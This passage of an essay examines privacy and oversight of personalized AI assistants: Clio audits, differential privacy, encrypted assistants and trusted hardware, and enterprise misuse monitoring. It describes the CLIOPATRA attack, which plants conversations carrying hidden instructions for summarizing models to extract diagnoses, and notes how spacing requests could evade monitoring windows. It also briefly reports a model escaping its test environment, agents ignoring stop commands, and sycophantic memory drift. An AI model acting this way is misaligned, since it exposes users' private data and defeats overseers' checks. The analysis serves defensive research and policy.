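Anthropic gave the summaries from the pilot to privacy specialists at Imperial College London and asked them to try to identify users. The specialists had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, and they identified nobody. But they linked one group to a popular open-source program, because the summary repeated some of the program's distinctive wording. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

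The audit tested what an outsider could work out from finished summaries, but not what someone could do by planting conversations in the data beforehand. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) developed such an attack in *CLIOPATRA*. Their attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the diagnosis. The attacker writes conversations similar enough to the target's that Clio puts them in the same group, and hides instructions in them for the models that write the summaries. The planted conversations also bring the group up to the minimum size, so a group of 50 may contain only one real conversation.

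Annamalai and colleagues attacked a local copy of Clio, built from Anthropic's published description, rather than the live system. They mixed invented medical conversations with 1,000 real conversations from WildChat. With Qwen models, which Clio's instructions weren't designed for, the attack extracted a diagnosis in up to 65% of cases, and its answers were almost always correct. With Claude models, the attacker named a disease in 17% of cases and was right every time. In those same cases, guesses based only on age, gender and symptom would have been right about 24% of the time.

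The attack became less effective as the dataset grew. Against Claude models, an attacker who knew five symptoms got a diagnosis in 26% of cases with 1,000 conversations, 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. For the few people affected, the diagnosis was still always correct.

Annamalai and colleagues ran Clio's final privacy check on 163 summaries from which they had extracted a disease, and it flagged none of them. The check looked for details that would identify somebody, and a summary about a 52-year-old man with kidney disease could describe thousands of people. But the attacker already knows who the man is and is only trying to learn his disease.

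When the researchers reported the attack, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and told them it was exploring better filters and tighter access. But it considers planting conversations impractical. It publishes the dates of a study only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to act or what question Anthropic was studying. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in a random sample from a very large number of conversations, end up in the right group, and get past automated and human review.

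Annamalai and colleagues reply that a researcher in the pilot, or a friend of one, could know the question and the dates in advance. Anthropic's analysis considers a malicious researcher and an outsider who plants conversations, but not the two working together. They say the system's privacy would then depend mainly on how hard it is to insert perhaps millions of conversations, which malicious actors reportedly do already. (Clio itself has caught networks of automated accounts, which shows both that such networks exist and that Anthropic can find some of them.)

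Random sampling may be a stronger defence than this reply allows. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, an attacker would have to submit about 49,000 planted conversations to get 49 of them into the sample. Planting more would not raise the target conversation's own 1 in 1,000 chance of selection, so an attack on one particular conversation would nearly always fail.

But this protection comes from examining very few conversations. A provider that wanted to check all its instances for drift would have to examine far more and would lose most of the protection. It could keep the results inside the company to hide them from outside attackers, but that would also hide them from the public.

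Summaries can also leak private details by accident. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) generated 3,000 artificial conversations and planted recognisable strings, such as fake email addresses, in about 60% of them. When summaries of groups of conversations quoted examples, 50 of the 52 groups that contained planted strings leaked at least one. Mehta then required at least 25 conversations per group and had software remove anything that looked like an identifier. The leaks stopped, but the number of published groups fell from 54 to 32.

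This test did not evaluate Clio, which has a model describe conversations in its own words. The perfect score after the fixes is less impressive than it sounds, because Mehta had given the software patterns that matched the planted strings. The software would have missed an identifying description such as "the only vet in a certain village".

### Differential privacy

Clio's protections depend heavily on models following instructions, and even when they do, exact counts can reveal suppressed information. Suppose Clio reports that in a group of 100 conversations, 70% of users showed low frustration and 29% showed medium. If it suppresses the "high" category for being too small, a reader can still work out that the category contains one conversation.

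Differential privacy deals with both problems. It is a mathematical guarantee that a published result would be almost equally likely without any one record, or any one person's records. Let $M$ be a procedure that involves some randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them has an extra record. $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results $E$,

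$$\Pr[M(D) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in E] + \delta$$

The privacy budget is $\varepsilon$, and a smaller budget means stricter privacy. The tiny allowance for cases in which the main guarantee fails is $\delta$. If we ignore $\delta$, adding Daniel's conversation can make any result at most 4% more likely with a budget of 0.04, up to 2.7 times as likely with a budget of 1, and up to 148 times as likely with a budget of 5.

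The usual method is to add random noise. Suppose 120 conversations contain praise for a risky investment. The software adds to this count a random number, positive or negative, whose average size is $1/\varepsilon$. With a budget of 1, the published count will be wrong by about 1 on average, and with a budget of 0.04, by about 25. An error of 25 hardly matters in a count of 5,000 but makes a count of 30 useless, so the loss of accuracy inherent in differential privacy matters most when counting something rare.

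In return, the guarantee holds no matter what the other records contain. Even if an attacker wrote every other conversation in the dataset, the same limit would apply to what the result could reveal about Daniel's.

Budgets also add up, so two reports on the same data with budgets of 1 each have a combined budget of 2. If the guarantee covers single conversations and Daniel has ten in the dataset, the budget for Daniel as a person is ten times larger. This matters for personalized assistants because the users with the most memory have usually had the most conversations.

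### Urania

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system like Clio, built at Google Research, that has this guarantee. The system groups conversations by finding the centre of each group with a differentially private method and assigning each conversation to the nearest centre. It then adds noise to the group sizes and drops the groups whose noisy sizes are too small. In each remaining group, a model chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. The software adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes a summary using only the keywords with the highest noisy counts.

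The model that writes the summary therefore never receives a conversation or a description of one. A planted conversation can still add votes for certain keywords, but it can't pass instructions to that model.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on a public set of chatbot conversations. They measured how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. Each budget in this table is the total for all parts of the process.

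| Privacy setting | Total budget ($\varepsilon$) | Most that one conversation can multiply a result's probability | Topics preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | unlimited | no limit | 91% |
| Very low | 17 | 24 million | 72% |
| Low | 14 | 1.2 million | 46% |
| Medium | 8 | about 3,000 | 27% |
| High | 5 | 148 | 8% |

The cost is severe. Even the strictest setting gives a fairly weak guarantee on paper, and it loses more than nine-tenths of the topics. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the loosest private setting to 300 at the strictest. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private grouping method systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, but they couldn't tell which kinds. (The third column is a worst case. Real attacks usually learn much less than the limit allows.)

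The private summaries that remained were no worse than the non-private ones. A model that compared the two chose the private version 62% to 70% of the time. But when it scored them separately for how well they described the original conversations, both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

Even a very loose privacy budget weakens the CLIOPATRA attack. Annamalai and colleagues ran it on a version of Urania with a budget of 25, looser than any private setting in the table. With Claude models, the attacker's answers were right 48% of the time, compared with 100% against Clio. With a budget of 50, the figure was 65%. Kairouz helped design both Urania and the attack, so this isn't an independent comparison of the two systems.

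Google has since used Urania on real users with a much stricter privacy budget. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, studied 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people generated or edited images. They published about 800 groups and the answers to 21 yes-or-no questions about how people used the tools, within a total privacy budget of 0.04 and without looking at any images or individual prompts.

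That seems to conflict with the earlier test, where a budget of 5 destroyed most of the detail. One likely reason is that Google's groups were larger, with about 2,600 conversations on average, while those in the earlier comparison were meant to have about 150, and larger groups can tolerate more noise. Google's study also looked for popular uses. Tucker-Ray and colleagues removed conversations that didn't clearly fit a category, and among recreational uses they kept only groups that matched trends already known from the press and social media. Looking for popular trends is close to the best case for differential privacy, whereas looking for a rare fault in an assistant is close to the worst.

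### Counting the same things every month

Urania has two other weaknesses as a monitor of drift. It forms new groups each time it runs, so a group found in March may have no counterpart in September. Its privacy guarantee covers each conversation separately, not everything a person has written.

*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, September 2026) addresses both. The analyst sets a list of concepts before the software processes the private data. For an assistant, the list might include "praises a risky financial decision" and "corrects a false medical claim". For each conversation, the software divides one point among the few concepts that fit best. It adds up the points for each concept, adds noise to the totals, and publishes only the highest totals, ten of them in the main tests. Razeghi calls this list a semantic plan. A language model then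 writes a report from the plan alone, and a separate program can reject the report if it contains claims the plan doesn't support.

To protect whole users, the software adds up each person's points and scales them down if they exceed a fixed limit. In the main user-level tests the limit was one point, so somebody with 200 records had no more influence than somebody with one. This guarantees heavy users' privacy, but it reduces the influence of people whose assistants have had the most opportunity to drift.

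Razeghi tested the method on consumer complaints, Amazon reviews and Yelp reviews, but not on chatbot conversations. The versions that add noise to every total kept most of the weight of the most common concepts, even with small privacy budgets. They did badly on rare concepts. When Razeghi planted a few records about an extra concept, the concept seldom made the published list, though it appeared more often as the number of records grew. A concept that isn't on the original list can never appear, so the method, unlike Clio, can't find problems nobody had thought of.

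Each new report also adds to the privacy budget used. If a provider published a monthly report with a budget of 1 per user, the total would reach 12 by the end of the year for anyone who used the assistant every month. In the worst case, including that person's data could make a particular series of reports about 160,000 times as likely as it would be without them. If budgets are simply added together, keeping the yearly total at 1 would require 12 times as much noise in each report. Tracking drift requires repeated measurement, so the provider would have to choose between frequent reports and accurate ones.

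Differential privacy also protects only the published results. Razeghi's method assumes a trusted curator who holds the original records and runs the software honestly. For a commercial assistant, that would normally be the provider. The provider could reduce the need for this trust by running the analysis in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor designed so that the machine's operator cannot read its contents. Outsiders could then check that the provider was running the approved analysis through remote attestation, in which the hardware provides signed proof of which software is running inside. The sealed hardware adds no noise, so it need not make the results less accurate. But if the provider also keeps the conversations on its ordinary servers, its staff can still read them there.

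## The case for histories that only the user can read

Some engineers favor designs in which the company running the assistant stores only encrypted text and the user keeps the key. The company then has nothing readable to leak or hand over, but it also can't check anyone's memory for drift.

### Marlinspike's argument

The best-known advocate of such assistants is Moxie Marlinspike, the engineer who created the encrypted messenger Signal and designed the protocol that also protects WhatsApp. In October 2026 he told the economist Tyler Cowen that AI companies look for misuse by scoring everything users do for "badness" and sending the worst cases to human reviewers. Constantin (2026), in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*, quotes him as saying that this surveillance machinery is larger and more efficient than any other in history.

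Marlinspike also thinks chatbots mislead people about who is listening. An assistant that gets to know its user feels like a friend, so people confide in it, but the company stores their chats and uses them for training and analysis. He compared this to "a huge group chat".

Both complaints apply to checks for drift, perhaps more strongly than to checks for misuse. Misuse filters are meant to find people who may be planning harm, while drift checks would be meant to find people like Daniel, whose only part in the problem was to believe his assistant. A memory state also condenses months of conversation into a page or two, so reading it can reveal more than reading a single chat would.

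Marlinspike wants companies to monitor the models instead of the users. Labs would build narrow models, each built to detect one kind of bad behaviour, and use them to check the general-purpose ones. According to Constantin, Cowen questioned whether one AI monitoring another counts as oversight, and brought up an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Marlinspike said that this kind of monitoring does count as oversight.

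According to the Conversations with Tyler page for *Moxie Marlinspike on Cryptography, Privacy, and Mass Surveillance (Ep. 297)*, Marlinspike tentatively prefers surveillance that people consent to over centralized surveillance, and he thinks law enforcement should stay deliberately imperfect. A service that nobody but the user can read will hide some faults and some crimes, and he seems willing to accept that.

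He has a stake in the question because he runs Confer, a private chatbot. He told Cowen that ChatGPT and Claude are not private services, though he thinks the big labs could build one. OpenAI said in November that it was testing the technique, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026).

### How an encrypted assistant works

Encrypted messengers are private because only the people in a conversation have the keys. A chatbot is harder to protect because one party is a model on a company's computer, and the model needs readable text. Cryptographers know how to compute on text without decrypting it, but the essay *AI Assistants* describes these methods as far from practical for AI models. Builders of private assistants therefore run the model inside a trusted execution environment and decrypt the text only there.

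Suppose Daniel had asked an assistant of this kind about the restaurant.

1. His phone creates a long-term key and keeps it. Confer derives this key from a passkey, the kind of login that replaces a password with a fingerprint or a face scan.
2. The phone contacts the sealed environment, and the two agree on a temporary key for the session. The company's ordinary servers pass the messages along but can't read them.
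3. The phone asks for remote attestation. The hardware signs a statement containing a fingerprint of the software it is running, and the phone compares this with the fingerprint of the published source code. If they differ, the phone sends nothing.
4. The phone encrypts Daniel's question, together with any notes or earlier chats the model needs. The sealed environment decrypts them, runs the model and encrypts the answer.
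5. The phone encrypts the finished conversation with the long-term key and stores it on the company's servers, so that Daniel can reach it from another device.

The signed statement in the third step also has to cover the temporary key. Otherwise, the company could show Daniel a genuine certificate from one machine while reading his messages on another. Each message also needs a number that is never used twice, or an attacker could record the message and send it again later.

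Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a prototype that follows a similar protocol on Nvidia's H100 chips. The sealed environment added just under 1% to the delay for a model with about 32 billion weights and inputs of about 8,000 tokens (several thousand words).

An outsider can audit such a system without seeing anyone's chats. Miller explains that public logs can preserve the certificates and code changes, so an auditor can later work out what ran on a given day. This audit checks whether the system kept Daniel's information private, but it can't show whether his assistant gave him good advice.

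Encryption also limits how the memory can work. ChatGPT's background process rewrites a user's profile from past chats. In an encrypted assistant, software could do this only on the user's device or in the sealed environment, and it could run in the sealed environment only if the user was connected or had left a key there. A user who wanted automatic memory might reasonably leave a key, but that would give the sealed environment standing access to the whole history instead of access for one conversation.

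### What the operator can still see

*Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did* (Goodin, 2026) describes Confer as giving strong assurances that the operator, hackers and the police can't read a user's data. But the operator of any such service usually knows who pays for an account, which network address a request came from, when it arrived and roughly how long it was. At launch, Confer limited free users to 20 messages a day and five active chats, and enforcing a daily limit requires counting messages. If an assistant searches the web, the search engine receives the query.

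The timing and size of encrypted answers can sometimes hint at the subject of a conversation, but they reveal very little about whether the assistant has drifted. The operator might notice that a user had gone from ten messages a day to 200, which could be a worrying sign or mean that the person had started writing a novel.

The software on the user's device is a weaker point than the encryption. It handles the key and the readable text, so an operator that sent one customer an altered version of the app could read everything that customer wrote. Publishing the source code helps only if somebody checks that each user receives the published version.

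### Doubts about the hardware

An ACLU of Oregon article on Meta's system for adding AI to WhatsApp lists three guarantees that a trusted execution environment has to provide: nobody can copy the data off the machine, the machine runs exactly the software the user expects, and the user can verify this remotely. Even perfect proof of which software is running doesn't protect the user if that software, or the chip it runs on, leaks the data.

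Meta's system shows how the second promise can fail. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits reports finding several vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. One general cause it names is "unmeasured input", meaning anything the software reads that its fingerprint doesn't cover. For example, if a machine loads a settings file after the hardware takes the fingerprint, somebody could change the settings to copy out every prompt, and the certificate would still look correct.

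The auditors found these flaws before launch, and Meta patched all of them. The audit can support either side, since even a company as large as Meta got the design wrong in ways that mattered, but outsiders could find the mistakes without reading any messages.

A harder problem is that users have to trust the chip. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* explains that secure enclaves separate the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it. If Daniel's provider rents machines with Intel and Nvidia chips, it would need a flaw in those chips, or the manufacturers' help, to read his chats. But Apple runs its private cloud on chips it designed, so its customers don't get this separation.

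Outsiders also can't easily confirm that a chip does what its maker promises. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* describes this as the biggest problem with the technology. The institute is interested in sealed hardware as a way to police agreements between countries on AI development. In 2025 researchers showed that they could extract secrets from several widely used designs by attaching fairly cheap equipment to a server's memory, and an assistant's operator has the physical access this requires.

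The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, is also doubtful. Its article *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026) is less concerned about AI features that run entirely on a phone, but questions whether sealed servers solve the problem for features that need more computing power. Other privacy advocates go further. Tech Policy Press' *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages* describes an analysis that found sealed hardware does not meet the strict confidentiality standard of end-to-end encryption. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, an ACLU blog post about Meta's system, says that confidential cloud computing has "shaky foundations", especially against a company as powerful as Meta.

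A recent case also provides weak evidence against sealed hardware. In autumn 2026 the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anybody who tried to use them. Miller reports that OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts on to many providers, then disconnected three of those providers. One was apparently Phala, which runs only private inference in sealed hardware. But one company out of three is a tiny sample, and we can't tell from a used secret where it leaked. It could have leaked before the prompt reached the sealed environment.

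These critics mostly compare sealed hardware with encrypted messaging, where no server ever decrypts the message. That is the right comparison for WhatsApp, whose users already had that stronger protection. But users of an ordinary chatbot rely on a company whose staff can open their chats whenever its policy allows. Sealed hardware is a large improvement for them, because the company would have to break its own system to read their chats.

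An encrypted history may also need to stay secret for decades, and someone who copies it now could wait for the encryption to fail. When Cowen asked whether AI's advances in mathematics would break cryptography, Marlinspike answered "I don't know". He thought some algorithms might need only longer keys, and that the industry could replace others in less than five years. New algorithms would protect future conversations, but not copies already stolen.

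### Which private assistants remember

Some private systems avoid drift by keeping no history. Meta's Incognito Chat keeps nothing after a conversation ends, so no memory can build up. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone, discards each request after answering it, and Google designed its Private AI Compute to do much the same for phone features. Neither Apple's system nor Google's is a private version of a full assistant with a memory, and Google's ordinary Gemini app is a separate service.

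This could change if other companies build on such systems. *Trustworthy privacy for AI* argues that Apple could open its private cloud to outside developers without adding much to the risks people already accept when they give an app their data. An app built this way could keep its own memory of the user, which its developer might be able to read even though Apple couldn't.

Proton, the Swiss encrypted email company, encrypts saved chats with its assistant Lumo so that it can't read them later. But Lumo doesn't use a trusted execution environment, as a commenter points out in a Privacy Guides forum thread about Goodin's article. Proton's servers therefore process the text in readable form before encrypting it, and users have to trust Proton not to keep a copy.

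| System | Lasting memory | Who could inspect an instance |
|---|---|---|
| Confer | Encrypted chats, plus personalization on the paid plan | The user |
| Meta's Incognito Chat | None | Nobody, after the chat ends |
| Apple's and Google's private clouds | None on the servers; personal details come from the device | The user, as far as the device displays them |
| Proton's Lumo | Encrypted saved chats | The user; Proton's servers also process new messages in readable form |
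| Agent on the user's computer, with a cloud model | Files on the computer | The user, plus the model's provider for whatever the agent sends |
| Agent and model both on the user's computer | Files on the computer | The user and anyone else who can open the files |

Confer is the encrypted service that matters most for drift. Particle.news' *Signal Founder Moxie Marlinspike Launches Confer, a Privacy-First AI Chat Service* lists personalization among the features of Confer's $35-a-month plan, so instances of Confer can diverge, and only their users can find out how.

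### Memory on the user's own machine

Keeping the memory on the user's own computer avoids most of the doubts about sealed servers. The ACLU writer calls running the AI locally the baseline step for anyone who wants AI in their private conversations.

Many AI agents already store their memory this way. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, keeps what it has learned in ordinary text files on the user's computer. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, reads standing instructions and notes from similar files. The user can open these files in any text editor, read the memory itself rather than a summary, and delete any line.

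But a file on the user's computer is private only as long as it stays there. Most people who run these agents connect them to a large model in the cloud, and the agent sends the relevant notes with each request, so the model's provider receives them in readable form. To avoid this, the user has to either run the model at home as well, which usually means a smaller and less capable model, or send the notes to a model in a sealed environment.

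Local files also make drift easier to measure, because Daniel could save a dated copy every month. If his assistant's advice seemed to change, he could load the old notes into the current model to see whether the newer notes or the newer weights caused the change. Software for tracking code changes would also show him which lines the agent had added between copies.

Reading those lines might not tell him much, because notes that look sensible can still do harm, as the programming tips did in Shao and colleagues' experiment. Local agents can also write to their own files without asking. The user has the right to inspect these files, but a person who installs an agent to save time will probably not read them.

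### Whether watching the models is enough

Marlinspike's proposal works well for faults that every instance shares. If a model flatters everybody, or helps with malicious code when asked in the right way, a lab can find this by testing its own copy, without needing any user's history.

The difficulty is with faults that come from one memory. The gap $G(m)$ between the scores with and without a memory $m$ can be split into two parts:

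$$G(m) = \bar{G} + d(m)$$

Here $\bar{G}$ is the average effect of memory over all users, and $d(m)$ is the difference between this memory's effect and that average. Suppose memory makes the assistant advise caution about money 5 percentage points less often on average, but Daniel's memory lowers the rate by 55 points, from 95% to 40%. Then $\bar{G}$ is −5 and Daniel's $d(m)$ is −50. A narrow model that examined only the general model without memory could not measure either number.

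If the narrow models run in the lab, on the lab's own test conversations, they are never exposed to Daniel's memory. If they run during his conversations, they can detect its effects, but then software is examining what a user says and does. Marlinspike might accept this if the software ran inside the sealed environment and sent nothing out, but nobody would see the results, and the software could only change the answer it was checking.

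His supporters can reasonably reply that labs can test their models with constructed memories. The experiments on sycophancy and refusals did this with fictional users, and a provider could do it on a far larger scale. Repeating the test of Daniel's assistant for 30,000 invented people, with 20 questions asked ten times each, would take 6 million answers, which is a lot for a university but affordable for a large AI company. The provider could use the results to get a good estimate of $\bar{G}$ for the invented people, measure how widely $d(m)$ varies among them, and then change the model so that even the worst of these memories did little harm.

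Constructed memories work less well for faults nobody has imagined, because a simulated user does only what its designers thought of.

Encryption makes this worse because the provider can't compare its users' memories with the invented ones. A provider that could read them could notice, for example, that real people return to one family decision for five months while simulated people change the subject after a week. Whether the operator of an encrypted service ran 30,000 tests or 30 million, all the tests might pass if none of the invented memories resembled Daniel's.

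Outsiders also need to know which model to test. Confer uses open-weight models, which anybody can download, so in principle an independent group could test them with any memory it liked. But it was unclear in January 2026 which model Confer was running, as heise online's *Confer* noted, and a user in the Privacy Guides thread made the same complaint. An operator that asks people to watch its models instead of its users should at least disclose which ones it runs.

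### The user as auditor

If only the user can read a history, only the user can inspect it, and how well they can do so depends first on what the assistant shows them. An incomplete summary like ChatGPT's is only a nuisance while OpenAI holds the full version. If an encrypted assistant showed only such a summary, nobody could read the whole memory, so the case for displaying everything it keeps is stronger.

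Seeing the notes is easier than noticing their effect. Suppose Daniel asked three money questions a week, and the share that got a cautious answer fell steadily from 95% to 40% over 20 weeks. The expected number of cautious answers would fall from about 2.9 in the first week to 1.2 in the last, or by less than a tenth of an answer each week. He also has no other copy of the assistant to compare it with, and he likes what it is telling him. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave more approval to potentially disempowering conversations, which suggests that many people in his position would be content.

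A deliberate test would tell him much more than his impressions. If he asked 20 questions about money, once with his memory turned on and once with it off, he could expect about 8 cautious answers with it on and 19 with it off, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The same test would miss a milder change, such as a fall in cautious answers from 95% to 85%, because getting about 17 instead of 19 could easily happen by chance. He would also have to suspect money was the problem to know what to ask, though a consumer group could publish sets of questions on common subjects for people to run at home.

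It is also unclear whose standard should apply. The developer may not have intended the change, but Daniel might say that he wanted a supportive assistant and got one. Many defenders of private histories would answer that this is his business, as it would be if he took advice from an over-enthusiastic friend. That answer is fairly convincing if he knows how much his notes have changed the advice, but weaker if he thinks anybody else would get the same opinion.

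Letting only the user read the history fails when the harm falls on other people. Guo and colleagues found that harmless personal histories made models more willing to help with dangerous requests. A user who wants such help has no reason to report that the assistant has started giving it, and in an encrypted service nobody else can report it. Testing models with constructed memories can reveal the general weakness, but catching a particular user who exploits it depends on the ordinary means of catching people who do harm.

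### Data donation

Users can also donate their records to researchers, which keeps the decision with the user and still produces evidence about real instances. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because users can decrypt the records and pass them on. But the app would need an export button, because a legal request to the operator, the route that ChatGPT's donors took, would yield only encrypted text.

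Dash and colleagues' study shows how much researchers can learn from donated data. Its donors averaged about 26 saved notes each, and only about one of those followed an explicit request to remember something. A user who tried to audit the memory by recalling what they had asked it to save would therefore miss nearly all of it. OpenAI had never announced how few notes came from explicit requests, and the researchers found this out by inspecting only the memories of people who had agreed.

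The study examined the notes ChatGPT had saved but didn't test whether they had changed its behaviour. To test that, researchers would need to run the comparison with and without memory on donated records, ideally with several copies from each donor, saved months apart. The donors' records also came from ChatGPT's older list of notes, so they can't show what is in the synthesized profiles on which its memory is now based.

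Donated samples have a bias that is hard to measure. People whose assistants have encouraged a delusion, an affair or a bad investment may be the least willing to share their records. If affected users are half as likely to donate as everyone else, catching a one-in-10,000 fault would take about 60,000 donors instead of 30,000. Researchers couldn't easily correct for this bias, because encryption would hide the records of users who didn't donate.

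Donors also disclose other people's private information. Daniel can consent to a study of his own finances, but his chats describe his brother-in-law's debts too. He could remove those passages, though that might remove the notes that changed the assistant's advice. Or he could keep the records at home, run the researchers' questions himself and donate only the scores. The researchers would then learn how much the assistant's advice had changed, but they would have to trust that he had reported the scores accurately.

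## The case for automated checks that report only warnings

When histories are encrypted, people like Daniel have to notice drift themselves, and they are badly placed to do it. One compromise is to let software read everything an instance remembers while people see only a warning, and only when the software finds something serious. OpenAI and Anthropic have both built similar checks for business customers, but these mostly look for people misusing the model.

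### OpenAI's encryption plan

OpenAI proposed a version of the compromise for ChatGPT in November 2025, after The New York Times, which was suing the company over copyright, demanded 20 million conversations. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) objected to the demand and outlined a longer-term plan. Client-side encryption, done on the user's own device, would help keep ChatGPT messages inaccessible to anyone else, "even OpenAI". Fully automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, plans to harm others or cybersecurity threats, might go to a small team of vetted human reviewers.

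These promises are hard to reconcile. If OpenAI can't read a chat, its reviewers can't either, unless the detection software can send them the text or the key. Software that can do this for a death threat could do it for anything else, so users' privacy would depend on the rules for escalation and on who can change them. OpenAI didn't explain in the announcement how it would handle this.

OpenAI has since released automated checks of this kind for businesses. They did not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, free or paid, when the company previewed them in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI was still testing private inference in November.

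### Private Safety Processing

Some businesses that use OpenAI's models in their own software have zero data retention, an agreement under which OpenAI does not store their inputs and outputs after answering. Software can still check each exchange before the text disappears, but it can't connect one exchange with another. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks in one conversation about weaknesses in a company's software, and in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. An honest security engineer might ask either question, but together they could be preparation for an attack.

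Private Safety Processing is OpenAI's attempt to find such patterns while keeping zero data retention. OpenAI previewed it in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) and began rolling it out on September 22. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the consultancy Convective, gives more detail on some of the steps, based on its reading of the technical guide.

1. A classifier, a program that sorts exchanges by risk, refers suspicious ones for further checks. A sampling rule also selects some others.
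2. The system encrypts those prompts and responses and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage, where they must stay for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index of where the records are, but no copy.
3. Automated software looks for patterns across related exchanges.
4. If it finds a risk, OpenAI receives the category of the alert and its severity. The customer receives the full alert.
5. OpenAI decides whether to take action against the account. The customer can investigate using its own records, and can choose to show them to OpenAI if it wants to appeal.

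Customers can also add their own key, so that OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt a record. But the software still has to read the text to analyse it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that, for both companies, a promise that employees can't see the data doesn't cover the company's systems.

OpenAI keeps images for human review if its software flags them as possible child sexual abuse material, whatever the customer's settings. Its terms for developers allow it to withdraw zero retention from a customer after written notice. It may then either keep encrypted logs that no person reads unless the law requires it, or let its staff read whatever its classifiers flag.

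A less prominent part of those terms excludes features that store conversations or searchable documents on OpenAI's servers until somebody deletes them from zero retention. This may matter more for personalized assistants, because a business that wants both zero retention and an assistant with a memory has to store the memory itself and send the relevant parts with each request.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule and its replacement

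Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required business customers who use its strongest models to let it, or the cloud company that sells them access, keep their prompts and answers for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. By default, no employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open it in certain cases, such as when software flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. The rule changed nothing for consumers, because Anthropic already kept their chats.

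Axios reported that Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, but called it essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. Less than a month later, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic offered to let customers hold the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts under their own keys, so that Anthropic does not hold it. Anthropic's software analyses the data for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons or the use of stolen passwords, and sends any alerts to the customer's staff. Kovacs's *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (2026) reported that the system entered public beta in late November.

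| Arrangement | Where the content is | Who can read it after an alert |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Customer's storage (flagged and sampled exchanges) | The customer, and OpenAI if the customer shares it |
| OpenAI, private retention | Encrypted logs on OpenAI's servers | Nobody at OpenAI, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI, safety retention | OpenAI's servers | OpenAI's reviewers |
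| Anthropic, standard terms for its strongest models | Anthropic's servers or a cloud partner's | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Customer's cloud account, if it chooses | The customer's staff |

The standard terms still apply to Claude Fable 5.2 by default, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, though eligible customers can have zero retention for a limited time while they move to the new system. Customers who switch must deal with the alerts themselves, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how long a period the software analyses, so it is hard to judge how far apart an attacker would have to space suspicious requests to escape notice.

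### Why these checks would miss Daniel's assistant

Both companies do mention faults in the AI itself. OpenAI's example is an agent that keeps working after the user tells it to stop, and Anthropic's is an agent that does something destructive on its own. But such behaviour is visible in the conversation record. When Daniel's assistant praised him for remortgaging his house, neither of them broke a usage rule, so the exchange contained no misuse for a classifier to refer.

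A 30-day record would also be too short. If the fall in Daniel's cautious answers were spread evenly over 20 weeks, it would be only about 12 points in any 30 days, and software would have to detect that change in a dozen or so conversations about money.

Finding this kind of drift requires the copied-memory test, which compares the model's answers with and without the user's notes. A provider could do this without human reviewers by running the test in sealed hardware and releasing only the score. None of the systems described above does this, but the parts exist separately. Jain and colleagues scored models with and without real users' context, and encrypted assistants already run models in sealed hardware. The check described below is still only a design.

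### A drift check that releases one score

1. The provider publishes a bank of test questions, say 20 on each of 12 subjects, and a rule for scoring the answers. The questions and the rule are part of the software whose fingerprint the hardware signs.
2. Daniel's phone checks the fingerprint and sends a copy of his memory into the sealed environment.
3. The software reads the memory and picks the three subjects he discusses most, which are money, health and family.
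4. A copy of the model answers each question ten times with his memory. The answers without memory are the same test for everybody, so the provider runs that half once for each version of the model.
5. A second model grades the answers, for example by counting those that advise caution.
6. The hardware releases one score and erases the answers and the copied memory.

Because the software chooses the subjects in the third step, no human tester has to learn what Daniel talks about.

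Suppose an assistant's memory of a user lowers the share of acceptable answers from 95% to 40% on money, from 96% to 94% on health and from 90% to 80% on family. The average fall is about 22 percentage points, but the largest is 55. It is probably better to report the largest, because the experiments on refusals suggest that memory mainly affects subjects close to those in the notes, and an average could hide a fault confined to one subject. The drawback is that each extra subject tested makes an assistant with no fault more likely to fail by chance.

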